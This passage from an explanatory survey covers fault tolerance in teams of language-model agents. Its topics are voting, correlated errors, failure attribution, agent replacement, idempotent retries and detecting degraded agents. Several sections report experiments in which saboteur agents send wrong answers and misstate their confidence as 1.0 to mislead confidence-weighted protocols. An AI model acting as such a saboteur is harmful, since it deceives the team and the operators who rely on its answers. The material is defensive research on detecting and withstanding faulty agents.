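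The calculation also explains how an extra path can do harm. The direct link in the flat team helped because it carried evidence unaffected by the fault. If the evidence already contains the error, the link gives the agent a second copy of it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an agent is more likely to adopt a false claim when several teammates repeat it. If each mention had an independent 30 percent chance of convincing the agent, three mentions would convince it 66 percent of the time, even if all three came from the same mistake.

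## Voting and agreement among language-model agents (from 2025)

A team can agree on an answer and still be wrong. Suppose four agents read an inspection report that lists three leaks. If all four answer "two", they agree on a wrong number. If one answers "five" and the others answer "three", they disagree, but a majority vote gives the right number. Algorithms for the Byzantine generals problem guarantee only agreement, while people who ask a team of language models a question usually want the right answer. Many papers treat agreement and correctness as the same goal.

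### Agreeing by discussion

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested agreement alone. Their agents had to settle on one whole number from 0 to 50, and no number was better than another. Each agent started with a random number and then repeated these steps:

1. It sends all the others a number and a short reason.
2. It reads their messages and votes to stop or continue.
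3. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

A run succeeded only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

If no agent is faulty, an ordinary program can reach agreement in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The language models agreed in 41.6 percent of 600 runs without faulty agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of time before agreeing, which is a failure of liveness rather than safety.

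Qwen3-14B also succeeded less often with a warning in its instructions that malicious agents might be present, although none were. Its success rate was 75.4 percent without the warning and 59.1 percent with it.

The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. Groups succeeded even less often, again mostly because they never finished, and they rarely settled on a bad value. The stopping rule explains part of this, because with four saboteurs among twelve agents, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. The saboteurs also had to send everyone the same message, which makes them more limited than Byzantine agents.

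Both models are small and belong to one family, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Designers can avoid relying on discussion by having an ordinary program exchange and count the answers. The language models then only have to answer questions and judge answers.

### Scoring every answer without a leader

Some earlier systems had a leader propose an answer, much like the primary in PBFT, and the other agents voted on it. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that each faulty leader wastes a round, which is slow with language models. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal when a better answer exists. Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

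1. Several workers answer the question independently.
2. Several evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including factual accuracy and logic.
3. The evaluators exchange scores by a method that prevents any of them from sending different scores to different peers.
4. For each answer, every evaluator calculates the geometric median of the scores. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score lists.
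5. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

All honest evaluators do the same calculation on the same scores, so they choose the same answer. A few extreme scores usually move a geometric median less than an average. In one example, eight honest evaluators rated the best answer highly and a saboteur gave it zero. The answer's average score was 78.9 out of 100, and its geometric median was 88.2.

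In that example, the system chose a correct answer with up to six saboteurs among the fifteen evaluators but failed with seven, when eight were still honest. Going by the published scores, a plain average would have failed with six, so the geometric median tolerated only one more saboteur.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 general-knowledge and reasoning questions correctly. Jo and Park report scores of 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting, but they didn't run those systems on the questions. They assumed that the leader would propose the answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list. A real leader might propose a better or worse answer, so the comparison is weak evidence that DecentLLMs is more accurate.

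Some scores were also wrong without sabotage. In the same example, one wrong answer received 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6. Combining scores robustly doesn't help when most honest evaluators misjudge an answer.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, give more weight to confident agents. Their method, CP-WBFT, has three steps:

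1. Each agent answers, and the system obtains a confidence between 0 and 1. In one version the agent states this number itself. In the other, a small classifier estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on answers they knew to be right or wrong.
2. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

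Suppose six agents answer 40 with confidence 0.6 and one answers 35 with confidence 0.9. A majority vote gives 40, but CP-WBFT gives 35.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine". With the classifier, the group answered all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions correctly in every topology. With stated confidence, it answered 90 to 100 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, but only 20 to 40 percent of the safety questions.

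The group's answer could be right even when its agents disagreed. With the classifier, all seven agents ended with the right answer in a fully linked network, but only three did in a chain and only two in a star with a weak agent at the centre. Such disagreement would matter if each agent then acted on its own answer, as robots would.

### Why this doesn't break the classical bound

Without signatures, a group of seven can tolerate only two Byzantine members. But the six faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that followed the protocol and reported their confidence honestly. In the classifier tests, for example, the strong agent ran LLaMA 3.1 and the weak ones ran LLaMA 3. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong.

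The classical bound is the number of members a group needs to guarantee agreement, whatever the faulty ones do. Zheng and colleagues instead measured how often a group found the right answer when confidence was a good indicator of which members knew it. When only one of seven members is honest, the classical agreement condition is trivially met, because that member has no other honest member to disagree with.

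Lee and colleagues object that a faulty agent can misstate its confidence. They tested CP-WBFT on competition mathematics problems, assigning each saboteur a wrong answer and a stated confidence of 1.0. Four agents using GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem alone, but got only 10 percent right after exchanging answers with three saboteurs.

The classifier would be harder to deceive if one trusted operator ran all the models, but an agent on someone else's computer could still report any number.

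### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores what senders claim about themselves. The designer chooses *F*, the largest number of faulty neighbours an agent should withstand, and each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores each one it receives.
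3. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. It revises its answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then scores the result.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the tests.

SAC adapts the W-MSR rule but drops only low scores, whereas W-MSR drops both extremes. The network must be (*F* + 1)-robust so that dropping answers cannot split the group into parts that no longer influence one another.

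If every agent has at most *F* faulty neighbours, no agent keeps an answer that scores lower than all the reliable agents' answers. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, because an overconfident agent can rate its own wrong answer highly and keep discarding the right ones.

In the test with GPT-5.6-sol, the four strong agents were right on 93 percent of the problems after using SAC, far better than 10 percent but slightly worse than the 100 percent they achieved alone. In the fully linked network, a plain majority vote on the first answers would also have been right every time, because four of the seven agents always answered correctly.

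SAC helped more in a group of small models tested on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The group had four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one saboteur. The weaker agents' accuracy rose from 42–44 percent to 55–60 percent, and the stronger agents' from 68 percent to 71–72 percent. SAC requires 13 language-model calls per agent, or 91 for the group, compared with seven for a single vote.

### Different models, same mistakes

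A mistake that most models share can exceed the limit on faulty members in any of these designs, even without a saboteur.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

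Newer tests also found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on unusual medical cases. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option.

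Weighting votes by confidence may not help, because models can be confident about the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, though on only 46 science questions.

Some of the overlap in models' errors comes from the test format. According to *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), models share a bias toward certain answer letters, which can look like a shared gap in knowledge. Testers can check for this by reordering the options.

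### What another voter adds

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* members' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the number of effective votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and measured a correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models at the same correlation could raise that only to about 2.6. The best single model did as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others. Giving more accurate models more weight recovered little of the loss. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors"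 may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better of two responses in the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
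| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate because its members were individually better. Voting was only about one percentage point more accurate than its average member. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but also more numerous. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the panel of eleven did best, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent for the three leading models.

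Voting works much better when the voters' wrong answers differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies each solved 30 competition mathematics problems once, and their vote was right on 70.0 percent. A vote among 32 answers from one of the models was right on only 43.3 percent. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that err independently seldom give the same one. When all four models agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5 percent of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9 percent on a set of graduate science questions. Some of the shared science errors came from a textbook convention that every model applied.

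Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared errors among 38 models. They measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing two models' responses together, after adjusting for how often each character occurred. The pairs that differed most by this measure shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs that differed least. How much the responses differed in meaning was almost unrelated to how many errors the models shared. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

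### Checking against tests and sources

Unlike a vote, a good check can pick out a correct answer that only one member found. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, while the vote was right on 84.3 percent. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the difference overstates what the models collectively knew.

Language models are often poor at checking answers. When Liu had one model score 12 candidate solutions to each of the 30 competition problems, its choice was right on 30.0 percent of the problems, while the most common answer among the 12 was right on 36.7 percent. Models trained to check mathematics did better. The best of them matched the vote among different models on these problems, but none beat that vote on the science questions.

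A team can check programs by running tests. Liu compared programs by running them on the same inputs. When the programs from all the models behaved identically, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent when the panel split. Agreement was a useful signal, but tests were still needed to find the roughly one in twenty unanimous programs that were wrong. Tests can also miss faults, especially if the same model wrote both the program and the tests.

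Factual questions need outside sources. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked one model each medical question eight times. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of these the shared answer was wrong. They then had the system search for evidence against the shared answer and asked the model again. This changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of right ones, depending on the test.

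Most unanimous answers are right, so even this difference doesn't justify accepting every change. Among 1,000 such answers, of which 134 are wrong, about 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones would change at these rates. Wang and colleagues instead treat a change as a reason to withhold the answer and refer the question to a doctor. They combine this with a check of whether the eight explanations support one another. Their system answered about 55 percent of the questions with unanimous answers, and 9.0 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

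Checks take time, so a team may want to run them only when its members disagree. Liu similarly saved computing by asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always asking all four and averaged 2.2 calls per problem. But a team that checks only disagreements will never catch a mistake that all its members share. Also checking a random sample of unanimous answers would at least show how common such mistakes are.

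## Finding, replacing and readmitting faulty language-model agents (from 2025)

A check can show that an answer is wrong without showing which agent made the mistake. Suppose four agents arrange the repair of the leaking pipe in room 14. The coordinator plans the work, the reader looks up the pipe's diameter, the buyer chooses a supplier and the payer sends the money. The building plans give a diameter of 28 mm, but the reader reports 22 mm. The buyer orders a 22 mm pipe, the payer pays €400 for it, and the coordinator reports that the repair can begin.

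The fault first becomes visible when a plumber complains that the pipe doesn't fit. The operator then has to find the agent responsible, replace it, resume the job without repeating payments, and decide when to readmit the faulty agent.

### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the example, the buyer could also have saved the job by checking the plans, but the reader's mistake is decisive because it came first.

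The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first judgements and settled those by discussion.

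The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when given the whole log at once, in 53.5 percent of cases on average. It found the right step most often when given one step at a time, but only in 14.2 percent of cases. Random guessing finds the right step in 19.1 percent of the short logs. GPT-4o did worse than that with every method when it wasn't given the correct answer to the team's task.

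Two methods from 2026 did much better by tracing how information moved through the team. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one agent to turn the log into a graph that links each piece of work to the earlier work it reused. A second agent starts from a suspicious point and follows the links backward. It shifts blame to an earlier agent only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from that agent.

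*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. EMFA selects up to four steps that may have caused the failure, then prompts a model to assess whether repairing each one would have prevented it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model didn't know the correct answer to the team's task:

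| Method | Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

These are among the best results of 2026, but even the best method misses the decisive step in about two-thirds of the long logs. EMFA's lead over the influence graph on those logs comes from two of the 58.

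Most of the influence graph's improvement on short logs comes from using a newer model, but a clearer log can make up for an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step in 20.6 percent of the raw short logs and in 54.0 percent with the graph. *ReCast* (2026) trains a program to rank the steps. The program ranked the right step first in 35.7 and 27.0 percent of cases on the two parts of a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. On the first part, it ranked the right step in the top five in 78.0 percent of cases, so a person could use the ranking as a shortlist.

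Accuracy at naming the faulty agent can be misleading, because some agents cause far more failures than others and guessing a frequent culprit scores well. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) leaves this measure out for that reason. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8 percent of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent. The agent's name is enough for an operator who only wants to replace it, but a developer who wants to correct its instructions needs to know what it did wrong.

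Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. An action made success impossible in only 66 of them (11 percent). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded.

The label for such a failure usually marks the point where the agent gave up, near the end of the run, so always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time in these tests. Several published methods still clearly beat simple rules like this one on other benchmarks.

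The same study tested ways to detect failures that nobody reports. A language-model judge labeled 99 percent of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the judge's confidence placed a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one in only 43 percent of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Ranking them by number of steps did so in 72 percent of pairs, and ranking them by how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs did so in 79 percent.

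### Looking for broken interactions

Some failures leave traces in the pattern of messages, which a program can check without judging what the agents wrote. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, do this with a Dynamic Interaction Graph, or DIG. The graph records each time an agent becomes active, which messages it received and which it produced. It also records whether the agent acted on a message, postponed it, forwarded it or discarded it. Before delivering a new message, the system checks the graph for seven patterns:

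| Pattern | Sign in the graph | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early finish | An agent submits the final answer while work is still open | Return the answer to that agent with a list of the open work |
| Missing finish | All work is done, but no agent submits an answer | Add a note that all work is done |
| Orphaned message | A message has had no recipient for too long | Return it to its sender |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent is active | Send all agents a new message |
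| Repeated forwarding | Agents keep passing on a message without acting on it | Add a note about the forwarding |
| Mixed origins | One agent receives results from unrelated parts of the work | Label each result with its origin |
| Repeated work | Several agents solve the same subproblem | Add a note about which results may overlap |

Yang and colleagues tested DIG on teams without fixed roles that had to split up a job, process the parts and merge the results. Their error score adds the share of work left out to the share done more than once. In a counting task, DIG lowered the average error in seven of eight set-ups, and in the eighth the error was already zero without it. With six equally capable agents, the error fell from 0.100 to 0.017 at the lower workload, but only from 0.850 to 0.775 when the workload doubled. Most runs took longer with DIG because the agents kept working on problems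 they would otherwise have left unsolved.

Each set-up had only ten runs, and the results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a single trial with 20 agents, the team produced a valid answer within 70 seconds with DIG, but failed to produce one within 120 seconds without it.

DIG would return the coordinator's report if the report arrived before the buyer had finished. It would not detect the wrong diameter, because the reader sent its message on time and the buyer acted on it.

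### Replacing an agent during the job

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a system of the same name that prepares replacements before work begins. The agent that receives a task lists the abilities the task requires and recruits a chosen number of agents for each. If it recruits two plan-reading agents for the pipe job, one is a spare.

The team stores its plan as a graph of subtasks, in which each link shows that one subtask needs another's result. For example, the team must look up the diameter before choosing a pipe, but it can look for a free plumber at the same time. The graph also records the ability each subtask needs and the agent assigned to it. If that agent fails, the team can keep the finished subtasks and reassign only the unfinished one, using a spare agent if it has one. Otherwise, the agent that noticed the failure looks for a replacement in its own list of agents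 and then asks the wider network.

PANDA can organize a team as a star around one coordinator, as a mesh in which all members communicate, or as a chain. A chain has no coordinator to keep track of the work, so each agent watches the next one. In the pipe example, this works as follows:

1. The reader sends the plan and the diameter to the buyer and keeps a copy.
2. The buyer chooses a pipe, passes the job to the payer, and sends the reader a "done" message.
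3. If the reader's failure detector, which uses the ping method described earlier, declares the buyer dead before the "done" message arrives, the reader sends its copy to a replacement.

If the buyer crashes after passing on the job but before sending "done", the job is reissued and two versions are under way. PANDA gives each reissued version a higher generation number, and every agent drops a version if it has already seen a higher number for that job. If the payer receives generation 2 first, it ignores generation 1 when that arrives.

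Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that required combining information from two Wikipedia pages. The agents used GPT-5.4-mini. In one test, at least one agent crashed during every task. PANDA completed all the tasks, and Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents completed none. These three systems had no way to recover from a crash, so they were certain to fail this test.

A task counted as completed if it got any answer, right or wrong. The next table shows answer quality from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. In the last column, one agent kept running but always returned an unrelated search result.

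| System | No faults | Crash in every task | One agent giving unrelated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA, star | 74.1 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| PANDA, chain | 75.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| PANDA, mesh | 79.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| Magentic-One | 48.5 | 0 | 52.3 |
| AgentNet | 77.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Internet of Agents | 81.3 | 0 | 27.3 |

The last column is a fairer comparison, because all the systems could keep running and all but Magentic-One could find a healthy substitute. PANDA's advantage there is still large, but an unrelated search result is easy to recognize, unlike a wrong measurement such as a diameter of 22 mm instead of 28 mm.

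Comparisons between the columns are less reliable. When each agent could search only half of Wikipedia, PANDA's star scored 54.6 without faults and 68.1 with crashes. Crashes alone are unlikely to improve answers, though a replacement agent may sometimes have had access to the missing half.

PANDA can also give a subtask to several agents at once and accept the first successful response. This avoids the delay of replacing a crashed agent, but unlike voting, it doesn't protect against an agent that quickly returns a wrong answer.

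### Resuming without paying twice

PANDA's coordinator can save checkpoints on another agent, so that if the coordinator crashes, its replacement can continue from the latest checkpoint instead of starting again. Each checkpoint contains the plan, the finished subtasks and their results, and the subtasks still in progress.

A checkpoint covers the team's own records but not what happened outside the team. Suppose the payer asks the bank to send €400 to the supplier. The bank does so, but its confirmation gets lost. After 30 seconds without an answer, the payer has no way to tell whether the request or the confirmation was lost.

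The table shows how much the supplier receives in each case, assuming that a second attempt goes through:

| What the payer does | Request was lost | Confirmation was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries again | €0 | €400 |
| Sends a new request | €400 | €800 |
| Repeats the request with the same identifier | €400 | €400 |

The last method makes the retry idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has the same effect as sending it once. The payer attaches an identifier to the request, such as "room 14, pipe, payment 1", and the bank stores it with the payment. If the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the original confirmation and sends no more money.

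The team has to save the identifier in a checkpoint before it sends the request. Otherwise, if the payer crashes while waiting, its replacement may create a new identifier and pay again. An ordinary program should create and store the identifier, because a language model asked to "try the payment again" might write a new request with a different identifier.

PANDA's generation numbers don't prevent duplicate payments. If the payer receives generation 1 and pays, it will still accept generation 2, because that has a higher number, and pay again. Both generations need to use the same payment identifier.

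When a service doesn't accept identifiers, the payer can ask the bank whether the payment went through before trying again. The payer can rely on a "yes", but after a "no" the first request may still be on its way. For a large payment, it may be safest to stop and ask a person.

None of this recovers the €400 the team has already spent on the wrong pipe. Going back to a checkpoint from before the order would correct only the team's records. To address the spending, the team needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling the delivery and requesting a refund.

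Compensation may be incomplete. If the supplier keeps 10 percent as a fee, the mistake still costs €40. Some actions, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person, have no real remedy. A refund request can also get lost, so it needs its own identifier and retry rule.

Teams can reduce the need for compensation by leaving hard-to-undo steps until last. If one order in 50 has the wrong diameter and each such order costs €40 to reverse, the average loss is €0.80 per order. Checking the plans again before payment is worthwhile if it costs less than that and catches nearly all the errors.

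### Testing whether an agent has recovered

The reader agent may have made a single mistake, or it may have become worse at its job, for example because its provider switched it to a weaker model. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a lasting decline in an agent that still responds a "gray failure", which is a partial failure in the terms used here. Its system protects the current task immediately but waits for more evidence before excluding the agent.

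Another agent with the relevant ability reviews each piece of work three times, scoring it from 0 to 1 each time. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the work. If their average score is 0.40 or lower, they replace the work with a corrected version. In one check of 64 final answers that reached this stage, the reviewers corrected 15 of the 32 wrong answers and made one of the 32 right answers wrong.

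MeshHeal also compares each agent's scores with those of its healthy neighbours on the same type of task. It averages the differences over the agent's last eight results and calculates

(agent's average shortfall − neighbours' median shortfall) / neighbours' spread

where the spread is the difference between the median and the lowest quarter of the neighbours' shortfalls, and counts as at least 0.10. Suppose the reader averages 0.60 while its neighbours average 0.90. Its shortfall is 0.30. If the neighbours' median shortfall is 0 and their spread is 0.10, the result is 3. The result determines how the team treats the agent:

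- At 1.2 or more, the agent is "watched". It keeps working, but two reviewers check everything it produces.
- At 2 or more twice in a row, it is "isolated" and gets no ordinary work.
- Once at least ten tasks have passed, an isolated agent can receive a real task as a test, which two reviewers check. If its result falls below 2, it returns to "watched", and if a later one is below 1.2, it returns to normal work.

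In the main tests, Chen and colleagues switched two of six agents from a model with about 120 billion parameters to one with 1 billion. MeshHeal then answered 83.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 80.7 percent for Symphony, the best of the other systems. It used about 51,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task, less than half as many as Symphony. MeshHeal reviews every result, which takes many tokens even when all the agents are healthy. A simpler system without these reviews used about 15,000 tokens per task, but its accuracy fell to 42.4 percent because one of the two weakened agents was its manager.

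In a separate experiment, the researchers restored the two agents. MeshHeal had isolated them after an average of 8 and 12 tasks and kept them isolated until they recovered. It then took another 45 or 46 tasks on average to return them to normal work. Tests are at least ten tasks apart, and the old low scores stay in the average until new ones replace them. More frequent tests would shorten the wait but give more work to agents that are still faulty.

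Excluding healthy agents can do more harm than keeping a weak one. In one test, each task needed two abilities, held by separate groups of three agents with one weakened agent in each. If a method isolated both healthy agents in the same group, the team could not finish any task. With one pair of models, a detector that used a fixed minimum score isolated all six agents, four of them healthy, which would leave nobody for ordinary work. Another standard method isolated two of the four healthy agents.

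MeshHeal, which compares each agent with its neighbours, isolated no healthy agents in these tests. But the method depends on most of the neighbours staying healthy. If one provider's update made them all worse at once, their scores would fall together and none would stand out. The robot swarms that learned what was normal from the majority had the same weakness.

Isolation also applies to the whole agent, even if only one of its abilities has declined. An agent that misreads plans but translates suppliers' letters well would lose both jobs. It could also return too early, because good results on two translation tests would be enough to let it read plans again. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the weakened agents became worse at everything. An operator could avoid the problem by testing the agent on plans before readmitting it to that job.
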